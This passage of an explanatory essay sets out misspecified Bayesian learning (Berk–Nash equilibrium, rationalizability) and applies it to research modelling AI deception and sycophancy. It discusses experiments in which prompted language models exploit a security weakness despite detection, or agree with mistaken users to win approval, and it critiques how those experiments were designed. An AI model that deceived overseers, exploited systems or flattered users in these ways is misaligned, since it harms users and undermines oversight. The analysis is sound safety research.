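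The worker's true ability is 1, but they are certain that it is 2. The true return is also 1, and the worker learns about it from output. Effort a reduces the worker's payoff by a²/2, so the worker does best by setting effort equal to the return. A worker who knew the return would correctly choose an effort of 1, despite being overconfident about their ability.

At an effort of 1, the worker expects an output of (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 but gets 2 on average. They can't explain the shortfall by lower ability, so they conclude that the return is 2/3. The return that best fits data from effort a is (1 + a)/(2 + a). The worker cuts effort to 2/3, and output falls short of expectations again.

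| Effort | Expected output | Actual average output | Return that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 |

These steps assume that the worker stays at each effort long enough for its data to outweigh everything earlier. A Bayesian who keeps all the data moves more gradually but ends up in the same place. The process stops where effort equals the return it appears to have:

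a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0, which gives a ≈ 0.618.

This is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. The worker's average payoff is 1.427, compared with 1.5 at an effort of 1. The worker started with the right belief about the return and the right effort, so learning has made them worse off. Greater overconfidence leads to lower effort. Effort would settle at 0.951 if the worker believed their ability was 1.1, and at 0.236 if they believed it was 5.

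At an effort of 0.618, the worker expects an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which is what they get on average. The divergence for this action is zero, so the equilibrium also happens to be self-confirming. Comparing forecasts with results would have exposed the wrong models in Berk's setting, but it finds no error here once the worker has settled. The worker's mistake is to think that another unit of effort adds 0.618 to output, when it adds 1.

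An agent in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium could correct its error by experimenting, but this worker could not. If they spent half their time at an effort of 1 and half at 0.618, the best-fit return would rise only to about 0.646, and no mixture of efforts between 0 and 1 can raise it above 2/3. The extra data would show that no single return fits both efforts, but a worker who is certain of their ability cannot draw the right conclusion from this.

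There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* describes a laboratory experiment in which overconfident participants repeatedly chose suboptimal actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the world. In some cases, letting them experiment and gather new information made things worse. These results support the mechanism, although a laboratory session is too short to test a claim about long-run learning.

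### The monopolist who never settles

The worker's actions converge, but an agent's actions don't always do so. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo use, the monopolist has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so its average revenues are 68 and 20. The monopolist doesn't know these figures and assumes that sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has α = 42 and β = 4, which are both outside those ranges.

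If the monopolist always charges 2, the only line in its class that gives sales of 34 at that price is α = 40 and β = 3. On this line, it would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, it learns that it sells only 2 units there. The lines in its class that fit this give sales of 26.8 to 30 units at a price of 2, for a revenue of at least 53.6, so it cuts the price. Neither price is an equilibrium on its own, and by the main theorem the monopolist's price cannot converge.

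There is one mixed equilibrium. If the monopolist charges 10 in 1/36 of the rounds and 2 in the rest, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 10/3. The expected revenues are then

2 × (40 − 20/3) = 66.67 and 10 × (40 − 100/3) = 66.67,

so the monopolist is indifferent between the two prices. It doesn't flip a coin, however. The fraction 1/36 describes how often it charges the higher price over a long history. When the share of rounds at 10 is below 1/36, the best-fit demand curve is flat enough for the higher price to look better, so the share rises. When it is above 1/36, the lower price looks better and the share falls. Using a method from their joint work with Yuichi Yamamoto, Esponda and Pouzo prove that the share converges to 1/36 with probability one, even though the price never does.

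The monopolist's loss is small, at 48/36 or about 1.33 per round. Its actual average revenue is therefore 66.67, exactly what it expects. The two match because, in this example, the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted revenue average to zero over the prices charged. An assessor who compares total predicted revenue with total actual revenue will find no discrepancy, but checking each price separately will show that the monopolist expects to sell 6.67 units at a price of 10 and sells only 2.

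Nyarko's monopolist converges to the best price when its model is correctly specified. The cycling comes from the wrong model, not from noise in the sales or a wish to experiment.

### Which equilibria can an agent reach?

An agent's behavior can also fail to settle when pure equilibria exist. Suppose an agent bets on heads or tails each time a fair coin is tossed, and its only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. Both hypotheses fit equally well however the agent bets. Always betting on heads is an equilibrium because the 0.75 hypothesis is a best fit and makes heads the better bet, and the 0.25 hypothesis makes always betting on tails an equilibrium in the same way. But the agent's belief swings between the two hypotheses forever, so it keeps switching its bets between heads and tails.

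Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack found a condition that rules this out, described in Esponda and Pouzo's survey. An equilibrium action is uniformly strict if it is the only optimal action under every best-fit belief. With finitely many actions and outcomes, an equilibrium is uniformly strict if and only if the agent will settle on its action with probability as close to one as desired, provided the agent's belief starts close enough to the best fit. Betting on heads fails the condition because tails is better under the hypothesis 0.25.

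An agent can move away from an equilibrium in which its belief is true. In another example from the survey, the chance of success is effort times ability, plus a base rate. Suppose the agent's ability is 0.2, and the agent thinks it is either 0.2 or 0.4. The agent also believes the base rate is 0.30, when it is actually 0.31. It makes some effort while it is unsure of its ability and none once it is certain. At zero effort the two hypotheses fit equally well, so certainty in either one is an equilibrium belief.

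If the agent is nearly certain of the truth and makes an effort of 0.05, its real chance of success is 0.32. The true hypothesis, an ability of 0.2, predicts 0.31, while the false one, an ability of 0.4, predicts exactly 0.32. The false hypothesis also fits better at any smaller positive effort. The agent therefore drifts away from the truth, but if it starts out nearly certain of the false hypothesis, it tends to keep believing it. Reducing the error in the base rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the range of efforts where this happens but doesn't eliminate it. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii extended the analysis to more than two levels of ability and found that the agent becomes certain of the highest one, whatever its real ability. An assessor therefore can't assume that a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct beliefs.

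When several equilibria are stable, chance can determine which one the agent reaches. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior each round and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In one two-action case, each action is a strict Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the agent eventually settles on one or the other with probabilities that can be calculated. Two copies of the same agent in the same environment could therefore settle permanently on different actions.

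Patience does not necessarily help either. Esponda and Pouzo prove their main theorem for agents that care only about the current round, but extend it to patient agents if the best-fit hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions taken. In that case the agent expects to learn nothing more from its usual actions, so it has no reason to change them to gain information. Before then, though, a patient agent may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting. According to the survey, Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack found environments where this prevents a patient agent from settling, even though an agent that cared only about the current round would settle.

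### Berk–Nash rationalizability

Convergence is often difficult to prove, and sometimes it doesn't occur. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a way to bound an agent's long-run behavior without first establishing whether it converges. For any set of actions A, let Γ(A) be the set of actions that are optimal under some belief that best fits data from some mixture of actions in A. The set A is self-justified if every action in A is also in Γ(A). An action is Berk–Nash rationalizable if it belongs to the largest self-justified set.

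The largest self-justified set can be found by elimination. We start with all the actions and remove those that are not optimal under any belief that best fits data from some mixture of the remaining actions. With fewer actions left, fewer mixtures are possible and so fewer beliefs can be best fits, which may allow us to remove more actions. We repeat this until no more can be removed.

For any mixture of the worker's efforts, the best-fit return lies between the returns that fit the lowest and highest efforts in the mixture. If effort can range from 0 to some large limit, the data can only support a return between 0.5 and 1, so the first round of elimination leaves efforts in that range. Data from those efforts support returns from 0.6 to 0.667, so the second round leaves efforts between those values. The next two rounds narrow the range to between 0.615 and 0.625, and then to between 0.618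 and 0.619, and only the equilibrium effort remains after every round.

The theorem is that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is in the rationalizable set. If there are finitely many actions, the agent eventually takes only those it will take infinitely often, and these come to dominate its history. Its beliefs are then close to best fits for mixtures of those actions, so each action it keeps taking must be optimal under such a belief. The actions taken infinitely often therefore form a self-justified set, which must lie inside the largest one. If only one action is rationalizable, the agent's actions converge to it, so the elimination above also proves that the worker's effort converges to 0.618. Neither of the monopolist's prices can be eliminated, because each is optimal given data from the other, and the monopolist does charge both infinitely often.

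But the converse of the theorem is false, and an agent need not take every action in the set. The safe and risky actions again give an example, this time with a true risk of 0.6 and an agent that considers every risk from 0 to 1. The safe action reveals nothing about the risk, so data from it fit every belief equally well, including the belief that the risk is 0.1. The risky action is optimal under that belief and is therefore rationalizable. Yet this agent will almost surely take the risky action only finitely many times. If it kept taking it, its estimate of the risk would approach 0.6, at which the safe action is better. So finding a harmful action in the set doesn't show that the agent will keep taking it.

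We also can't tell from the set whether an agent will settle. In a model of honest and sycophantic answers, Xu and colleagues find that both answers are equilibria under some rewards and neither is under others, but both are rationalizable in either case.

Showing that a harmful action is outside the set gives an assessor a stronger result. If the assessor is right about the objective process and the model class, the agent will either never take the action or eventually stop taking it. But the theorem doesn't limit how many times the agent takes it before stopping, which matters a great deal if even one time would be unacceptable.

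## Can an agent's conduct stay the same whatever the real risk is?

Xu and colleagues use this theory to explain deception by AI systems. Their agent chooses repeatedly between an honest action and a deceptive one that somebody may detect, and it considers only a limited range of detection risks. They conclude that its long-run behavior depends on that range and on the break-even probability, but not on the real risk. This is right when every risk the agent considers is on the same side of break-even. When the range includes risks on both sides, the real risk matters a great deal, and a Bayesian agent that keeps all its data eventually stops deceiving if the real risk is above break-even.

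### The model

The model has the structure of the running example, with honesty as the safe action, deception as the risky one and detection as failure. The agent knows the payoffs but not the real probability of detection, p. Its model class is an interval, so it can only believe that p lies somewhere from l to h. Xu and colleagues mostly assume that p is above break-even, which makes honesty the better choice, and ask whether the agent will find this out.

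If the agent is always honest, every hypothesis in its interval fits equally well. If it deceives in some share of rounds, it sees detections at rate p. The KL divergence of a hypothesis θ from the truth then changes with θ at the rate

(θ − p) / (θ(1 − θ)).

This is negative when θ is below p and positive when θ is above it, so the fit improves as θ moves toward p from either side. The best-fit hypothesis is therefore p if the interval contains it, and otherwise the endpoint nearest to p. If the real risk is 0.6, an agent with the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 learns the truth, and one with the interval from 0.9 to 1 comes to believe the risk is 0.9.

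The best-fitting hypothesis is the same however often the agent deceives, as long as it sometimes does, because only deceiving gives it any information. For Nyarko's monopolist, by contrast, the best fit depended on its actions. Here the agent's behavior affects whether and how fast it learns, but not what it would eventually learn.

### Where the interval lies

The theorem in *Epistemic Traps* assumes that the real risk is above break-even and covers three positions of the interval. In a remark after the proof, Xu and colleagues work out what happens when the risk is below break-even. The table combines both cases.

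| Risks the agent can imagine | Equilibrium if the real risk is above break-even | Equilibrium if the real risk is below break-even | Rationalizable in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below break-even | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| On both sides | Honesty | Honesty and deception | Honesty and deception |
| All above break-even | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty |

The top and bottom rows need little theory. If every hypothesis favors the same action, so does every weighting of them, and no evidence can change the agent's choice. The same would hold for a patient agent, since information has no value to an agent that would act the same way whatever it learned. It would even hold for an agent that didn't use Bayes' rule, as long as its beliefs stayed inside the interval.

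The payoffs still matter in these cases because they set the break-even probability, although Xu and colleagues state in their paper's highlights that deception depends on the agent's beliefs rather than on the size of the penalties. If the penalty for detection rises from 100 to 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 0.08, which is within the range of the agent that can imagine risks only up to 0.1. If the real risk is 0.6, a few detections push that agent's belief toward 0.1, where deception is worth 90 − 100 = −10, and it switches to honesty. Deterring an agent that could imagine risks only up to 0.01 would take a penalty of more than 8,900. So an overseer who cannot change an agent's beliefs about detection may still be able to deter it, if the agent knows the penalty and can imagine some risk of incurring it.

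A misspecified class can also lead to the right action. An agent that considers only risks from 0.1 to 0.5 cannot believe a real risk of 0.9, but after enough detections its estimate is close to 0.5. It then values deception at about 0 and prefers honesty, which is worth 10. With a single interval like this, an assessor only needs to know whether the risk in the interval nearest to the true risk is on the same side of break-even as the true risk.

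The claim about real risk fails in the middle row, a case Xu and colleagues call "brittle alignment". Honesty is an equilibrium and deception is rationalizable because an honest agent's experience never contradicts its estimate of the risk, whether high or low. Xu and colleagues point out that the set of rationalizable actions is the same for every real risk above break-even. It is also the same for every real risk below break-even, so it cannot show the difference that the real risk makes. If the real risk is 0.2, an agent that keeps deceiving sees few detections and has good reason to continue. If it is 0.6, the agent sees enough detections that it eventually stops.

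### Why the agent stops

The main theorem on Berk–Nash equilibrium gives only part of this result. It implies that deception cannot become permanent when the real risk is above break-even. It does not rule out the agent alternating between honesty and deception forever, as the monopolist does with its prices, but a short additional argument does.

Suppose the agent's interval includes values above and below the break-even probability c, and its prior gives some weight to every part of the interval. Suppose also that the agent keeps all its data, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the higher expected payoff. If p is greater than c, then with probability one the agent deceives only finitely many times. The proof has four steps.

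1. The expected payoff from deception falls in a straight line as the risk rises, so the agent needs only the average risk under its posterior. It never deceives when this average is above c.
2. Let m_k be the average after k attempts at deception. Honest rounds do not change the posterior, so m_k depends only on the results of those k attempts. We can therefore imagine an endless list of results drawn in advance, each a detection with probability p, from which the agent reads one entry per attempt.
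3. The entries in the list are independent draws from one distribution, so Berk's theorem applies to them. With probability one, m_k tends to the best-fit hypothesis, which is the smaller of p and h. Both are greater than c, so there is some number K such that m_k is above c whenever k is at least K.
4. If the agent ever made K attempts, its average would be above c and it would not make another. It therefore makes at most K attempts.

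The agent stops the first time its average rises above c. It never resumes, because being honest gives it no new information. A patient agent that discounts future payoffs also stops eventually. As its belief settles, another attempt has almost no value as an experiment and still has a lower expected payoff than honesty.

For example, suppose the agent with the lopsided prior, whose only hypotheses are risks of 0.1 and 0.6, now starts with lower odds of 9 to 1 in favor of 0.1. The real risk is again 0.6. If the first two attempts both fail, its beliefs change as follows.

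| Detections so far | Weight on 0.6 | Average risk | Perceived value of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |

After the second detection, the agent permanently prefers honesty. By then it has lost 200, whereas two honest rounds would have earned it 20. The chance of two detections in a row is 36 percent. If one of the attempts succeeds, the agent needs more evidence before it stops. Overall, it stops within five attempts about 71 percent of the time and within nine about 91 percent. On average, it makes about five attempts and ends up roughly 155 worse off than if it had been honest from the start.

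The argument depends on the interval having no gaps. Suppose the agent's only hypotheses are that the risk is 0.1 or 0.95, and the real risk is 0.5. The first hypothesis is below break-even and the second is above it. Their divergences from the truth are 0.51 and 0.83, so 0.1 fits best and the agent may go on deceiving forever, even though it would be deterred if it believed the risk was 0.95.

No limit on K holds for every real risk, either. With a continuous interval, an agent may need a very large number of attempts if the real risk is just above break-even. Each attempt then lowers the agent's payoff only slightly. At a risk of 0.46, for example, deception is worth only 2 less than honesty. But for the people it deceives, the number of attempts may matter much more than the agent's payoff.

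### Fears that the agent never tests

When the real risk is below break-even, the agent can make the opposite mistake of avoiding an action worth taking. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, analyzes this mistake with the example of a walker who must either cross grass that may hide a snake or make a long detour. The walker is a patient Bayesian who considers every risk from 0 to 1, so the model class is correct. The walker learns about the risk only by crossing.

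De Lara shows that the best policy switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only after a bad outcome. If the real risk is below break-even, a walker who stops crossing has always overestimated that risk. The walker decides when to stop by using the Gittins index, the sure payoff per round that would be as attractive as continuing to experiment. The index is never lower than the expected payoff from crossing once, because crossing also gives information. When the index has fallen to the payoff from the detour, the expected payoff from crossing can be no higher, so the estimated risk is at or above break-even.

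The agent with hypotheses 0.1 and 0.6 can also make this mistake. Suppose the real risk is 0.1, so that deception is worth 80. The chance that the first two attempts both fail is 1 percent. Counting longer sequences, the chance that the agent gives up at some point is about 2.3 percent, and if it does, it forgoes 70 a round forever.

Psychologists and organization theorists know this pattern as the hot stove effect, a term that *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) traces to Jerker Denrell and James March in 2001. After a bad experience with something, people avoid it, so they don't collect the evidence that would correct a false impression. Researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The 2024 paper extends the theory to people who sample less after a bad experience but don't stop altogether. It also proves that a Bayesian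 learner's beliefs are not biased on average.

That is consistent with De Lara's theorem because the two results average over different cases. De Lara fixes a low real risk and looks at the agents that stop. Suppose instead that the prior is right, so the risk is 0.1 in nine environments out of ten and 0.6 in the tenth. Nearly all the agents that face the high risk stop, along with 2.3 percent of those that face the low risk. About five out of six agents that stop are therefore right to do so.

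In the deception model, the agent's mistaken fear helps the overseer by keeping the agent honest, but this honesty may not last. For example, an agent might consider every risk from 0 to 1 equally likely and stay honest because it values deception at 0. If it deceives once by accident and nobody notices, its average estimate of the risk falls to 1/3 and the value of deception rises to 33, so it will deceive again. An assessor who looks only at the agent's earlier record would see no sign that this could happen.

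### The experiment with language models

Xu and colleagues tested the model on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, the language model chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it. The payoffs were those of the running example, with reporting as the safe action. The real chance of being caught was set at eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

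The researchers used written instructions to create three kinds of agent. An "overconfident" agent was supposed to believe that the risk was below 10 percent, and a "pessimistic" agent that it was above 90 percent. A "conflicted" agent was supposed to estimate the risk from how often detection occurred, but keep its estimate between 10 and 60 percent. Each run lasted 50 steps, and at each step the language model could see the actions and results of the previous ten steps. The researchers ran every combination ten times with different random seeds and measured the rate of deception over the last 20 steps.

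This design comes to 1,980 runs, or 99,000 choices. (The more than 30,000 trials that Xu and colleagues report on their project page also include their experiments on sycophancy.)

| Agent | Observed rate of deception | Rate for a Bayesian with full memory |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Near 100 percent at every risk level | 100 percent |
| Conflicted | Intermediate, falling as the risk rises, often above zero even past 0.45 | Falls to zero when the risk is above 0.45 |
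| Pessimistic | Near zero at every risk level | Zero |

Xu and colleagues report that in all six language models, the overconfident agents went on exploiting even when the system caught them every time, and the pessimistic ones kept reporting even when there was no risk. The researchers describe this as a complete decoupling of behavior from the real risk. That description fits those two kinds of agent, but not the conflicted agents, which deceived less as the risk rose.

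### Belief or obedience?

The theory predicts the flat rates of the overconfident and pessimistic agents, but we would also expect them from language models that simply follow instructions. The overconfident agent was instructed to act as an attacker and to seldom revise its estimate, even after failures. The pessimistic agent was instructed to act as a cautious researcher and to make safety its top priority. These instructions affected the agents' roles and goals as well as their beliefs about risk, and they largely prescribed the resistance to evidence that the experiment was meant to demonstrate.

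Xu and colleagues defend their method by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference. On this view, the text in the prompt represents the agent's current belief, and adding new results to the prompt works like updating that belief. But even if language models do learn this way, an instruction to believe that the risk is below 10 percent might work as an ordinary prior that evidence can overturn, as a strict limit on belief, or as a command about what to do.

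Changing the payoffs would help distinguish between these explanations. An agent that really believed the risk was 5 percent would stop exploiting if the penalty rose from 100 to 2,000, because the exploit would then be worth 95 − 100 = −5. An agent playing an attacker might continue. An agent that really believed the risk was 95 percent would take the exploit if the reward for success were 3,000, because the exploit would then be worth 150 − 95 = 55. An agent that put safety first might still refuse. Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed, so their results cannot distinguish between the explanations.

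The experiment is still relevant in practice because developers use written instructions to control deployed systems. It shows that a few sentences about risk and role can outweigh ten consecutive failures that a language model can see in its prompt. It is much weaker evidence that language models acquire such limits on their beliefs in training, which Xu and colleagues need to explain deception that nobody asked for. It also gives limited support to their proposal to make systems safe by restricting what those systems can believe.

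### What a ten-step memory does

The short memory matters most for the conflicted agents. The proof that deception stops requires an agent that keeps all its data, but these agents could see only the last ten steps. An agent that reported for ten steps in a row lost its record of earlier detections.

Suppose a conflicted agent deceives whenever the last ten steps contain no attempts, which would be reasonable if it started from 0.35, the middle of its interval. Otherwise it deceives only if the system caught fewer than 45 percent of the attempts in those ten steps. When the real risk is 1, the system catches the agent's first attempt, and the agent reports for the next ten steps. The detection then drops out of its record, and it tries again. It deceives once every eleven steps forever, even though it has failed every time. Under the same rule, the agent deceives in a little over 20 percent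 of steps when the real risk is 0.6, and in every step when there is no risk. The rate falls as the risk rises but never reaches zero, much like the rates that Xu and colleagues observed.

They attribute the remaining deception above break-even to the agents' ability to interpret the risk optimistically, which keeps deception rationalizable. But a Bayesian with full memory can include an equally optimistic hypothesis and still stop deceiving. In the example with hypotheses 0.1 and 0.6, fewer than one such agent in 100 would still be deceiving by step 31, when the measurement began. Forgetting is therefore a simpler explanation, although random variation in the language models' answers or a failure to follow the instructions may also have contributed. Longer runs would not show which explanation is right, because the agents would keep forgetting. Giving them a complete record, or a running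 count of attempts and detections, would be a better test.

The theory also does not predict how often a conflicted agent deceives. Both actions are rationalizable for this agent, and it need not keep taking both, so any rate from zero to 100 percent would have been consistent with the theory. The intermediate rates therefore do not confirm it.

An agent that cannot imagine a high risk would deceive after any number of failures, so memory should make no difference to it. But the overconfident language models never saw more than ten failures at once. They might have abandoned the estimate they were instructed to use if they had seen all 50 steps.

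### Evidence from other experiments

No one seems to have independently replicated the deception experiment yet. Two later benchmarks measure how circumstances affect deception by language models, but neither places similar limits on the models' beliefs about risk.

*DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to deceive: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These inducements increased deception in the nine frontier models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. This suggests that external conditions affect how current systems behave, but it does not contradict Xu and colleagues' theorem. An incentive may change the payoffs and so the break-even probability, and an opportunity may change how likely detection seems. The benchmark also doesn't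 show what a system would learn from being caught repeatedly.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to the question by making punishment transparent, hidden or anonymous in games between agents at different levels of a hierarchy. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was transparent, but deceived in 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of cases, respectively, when it was anonymous. Gemini's rate was 4.2 percent with transparent punishment, 11.3 percent with hidden punishment and 7.3 percent with anonymous punishment. DeepSeek never deceived in any condition, and Qwen deceived about equally often whether punishment was transparent (21.4 percent) or anonymous (21.7 percent).

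The experiment varied who could see the punishment, not the probability of detection, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek and Qwen ignore the real risk. A system may also be honest for reasons unrelated to punishment. Qwen's steady rate of about 21 percent doesn't fit the simple model either, in which an agent should always deceive if all the risks it can imagine are below break-even and never deceive if they are all above. That rate would need a further explanation, such as a mixture of situations with different payoffs.

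## Is it enough that the better action is rewarded more often?

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. A possible remedy is to approve honest answers more often than sycophantic ones. In Xu and colleagues' model, this works for an agent that knows how often each kind of answer is approved, but it can fail for an agent that assumes one kind can do well only if the other does badly.

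### One parameter for two chances

A user states a mistaken belief, and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. The true chance of approval is p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting (S for sycophancy, H for honesty). The agent assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so the two chances add up to one. It can believe that users reward agreement or that they reward honesty, but not that they usually reward both, or neither.

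This class is misspecified whenever p_S + p_H is not 1. It still passes Xu and colleagues' practical test for misspecification, because θ = p_S fits agreement perfectly and θ = 1 − p_H fits correction perfectly.

For this agent, approval of an agreement and disapproval of a correction are the same kind of evidence, since it gives each of them probability θ. The best-fit θ is therefore the share of rounds that produce evidence of this kind. If the agent agrees in a share π of rounds, that comes to

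θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

The agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5 and to correct if it is below. The possible outcomes fall into four regions, and the table gives an example of each.

| p_H | p_S | Range of θ* | Equilibrium of this agent | Choice if it knew p_H and p_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | Agree | Agree |
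| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Either, or an unstable mixture | Correct |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | A mixture with 25 percent agreement | Correct |

In the first two rows, the agent's mistake doesn't change what it does. The agent is sycophantic in the second row because the users reward sycophancy.

### When users usually approve of both

With p_H = 0.9 and p_S = 0.6, the best fit is θ* = 0.1 + 0.5π, which exceeds 0.5 when π is above 0.8. An agent that has agreed in more than 80 percent of a long history will therefore keep agreeing. In general, the threshold for π is (p_H − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1).

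If the agent always agrees, it settles on θ = 0.6. This value correctly predicts that agreement wins approval 60 percent of the time, but it also implies that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, when the real figure is 90 percent. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.3 approvals per round, and nothing it sees contradicts its belief.

Agreeing in exactly 80 percent of rounds is also an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows. The agent ends up always agreeing or always correcting, depending on its prior and on chance. Suppose it initially treats every θ as equally likely and flips a coin when it is indifferent. It then agrees whenever it has more pieces of evidence for agreement than against, and in about 17 percent of runs it ends up always agreeing. If its prior is worth three extra pieces of evidence for agreement, that share rises to about 75 percent.

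The same mistake can also keep an agent honest. If p_S is 0.9 and p_H is 0.6, a well-informed agent that cares only about approval would always agree with users, but the one-parameter agent keeps correcting them if it has agreed less than 20 percent of the time so far.

### When users usually approve of neither

With p_H = 0.4 and p_S = 0.2, the best fit is θ* = 0.6 − 0.4π. An agent that always agrees wins approval 20 percent of the time and infers that correcting would win it 80 percent of the time, so it switches to always correcting. It then wins approval 40 percent of the time and infers that agreeing would win it 60 percent of the time, so it switches back.

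This case has a mixed Berk–Nash equilibrium but no pure one. If the agent agrees in 25 percent of rounds, θ* is exactly 0.5, so the agent expects 50 percent approval from either action and is willing to mix them. Esponda and Pouzo's general existence theorem already implies that an equilibrium exists. Xu and colleagues call the case a two-cycle with no Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they check only pure equilibria.

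Like Nyarko's monopolist, a Bayesian with full memory never settles on one action, but its share of agreement approaches the equilibrium value of 25 percent in the long run. With the even prior from the last example, it switches between the two actions in about 26 percent of rounds rather than strictly alternating.

The agent wins approval in 35 percent of rounds, but would win it in 40 percent if it always corrected. It expects 50 percent, so comparing its total predictions with its total results would reveal the error. The monopolist's average revenue, by contrast, matched its expectations.

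### An agent that treats the two chances separately

Xu and colleagues compare the one-parameter agent with an agent whose beliefs match the true chances, which corrects users whenever p_H is greater than p_S. The one-parameter agent is certain to settle on correction only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5, a much stricter condition.

However, their comparison agent already knows the truth, and an agent that has the right model class but still has to learn can also get stuck. Suppose it estimates the chances of approval for agreeing and correcting separately, expects corrections to win approval half the time, and begins by agreeing. If the true chances are p_S = 0.6 for agreeing and p_H = 0.9 for correcting, it soon learns that agreement wins approval more than half the time, and it may never try a correction. This is an identification failure, but it produces the same behavior as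 the misspecified class.

Suppose an overseer makes both agents correct the user in one round out of ten. The agent with separate estimates learns that 90 percent of corrections win approval and switches permanently to correcting. The one-parameter agent sees the same results, but its best fit is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. It therefore expects only 45 percent of corrections to succeed, and it goes back to agreeing whenever it has the choice. It would switch only if corrections made up more than 20 percent of its history.

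The threshold is 0.5 because the agent assumes that the two chances add up to one. If the agent thought they added up to 1.2, the same four regions would have boundaries at 0.6. To use the stricter condition, an assessor therefore has to know what total the agent assumes.

The answer also depends on how people give feedback. If an annotator always compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one and must pick one, p_S and p_H add up to one. The agent's hypothesis class is then correct, and it is enough for p_H to exceed p_S. The two troublesome regions can arise only if people rate each answer separately or compare it with other kinds of answer.

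Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent but false answer and correction with an accurate one.

### The experiment with mistaken users

To test the model, Xu and colleagues used the same six language models as in the deception experiment, with the same ten-round memory, 50-round runs and ten random seeds. In each round, a simulated user made a factual error, such as believing that the earth is flat, and the language model chose to agree with the user or correct the error. It then received a score of 1 or 0, drawn at random with a probability set for that action. The researchers prompted it to maximize user satisfaction and to check the record of past rounds for what had earned a reward.

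The researchers tried ten values of each chance, giving 100 combinations and 50,000 choices per language model. They measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched actions in the last fifth of each run.

When correction usually won approval and agreement usually didn't, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six models. When the reverse was true, the models agreed almost all the time. When both usually won approval, the rate of agreement varied widely between runs, and some runs stayed with agreement. When both rarely won approval, the models switched between them most often. These results match the four regions.

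### Could a simpler rule give the same results?

According to the theory, these results come from a belief that more approval for one action means less for the other. But an agent with no model of users could produce similar results by repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure. This rule gives the following long-run rates.

| p_H | p_S | Rounds in which the rule agrees | Rounds in which it switches |
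|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 22 percent | 31 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 78 percent | 31 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 percent | 16 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 43 percent | 69 percent |

The rule switches most when both chances are low, as the language models did. It can also appear to have settled on one action when both chances are high. If both are 0.9, it switches once in ten rounds on average, so about 39 percent of runs would show a single action throughout the last ten rounds. But it agrees too often in the first row, where the language models hardly agreed.

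An agent with separate estimates and a ten-round memory would fit better. After ten rounds of the same action, it has no record of the other one. If it then assumes that the other action has even odds of success, it keeps its current action as long as that action succeeds more than half the time, and otherwise switches. This gives the same four regions with the same boundaries at 0.5, although the agent never assumes that the two chances add up to one. When both chances are low, it keeps switching because it forgets how often the other action failed.

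Some evidence suggests that neither simple rule describes language models in general. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold. When each planet yielded gold 25 percent of the time, the models switched after only 3 to 9 percent of failures under the least random settings. They behaved most like a learner that updates slowly and nearly always takes the option it values more. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarizes earlier work that also found that language-model agents explore too little, partly because they favor whichever action is most frequent.

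These results are also a problem for Xu and colleagues, because a one-parameter agent would switch often in such an environment. The two set-ups differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues ran 100 rounds and gave the options neutral names, whereas the choice between agreeing and correcting has a meaning that the language models know from training. We can't tell which difference matters, but language models evidently don't always respond to poor rewards by switching often.

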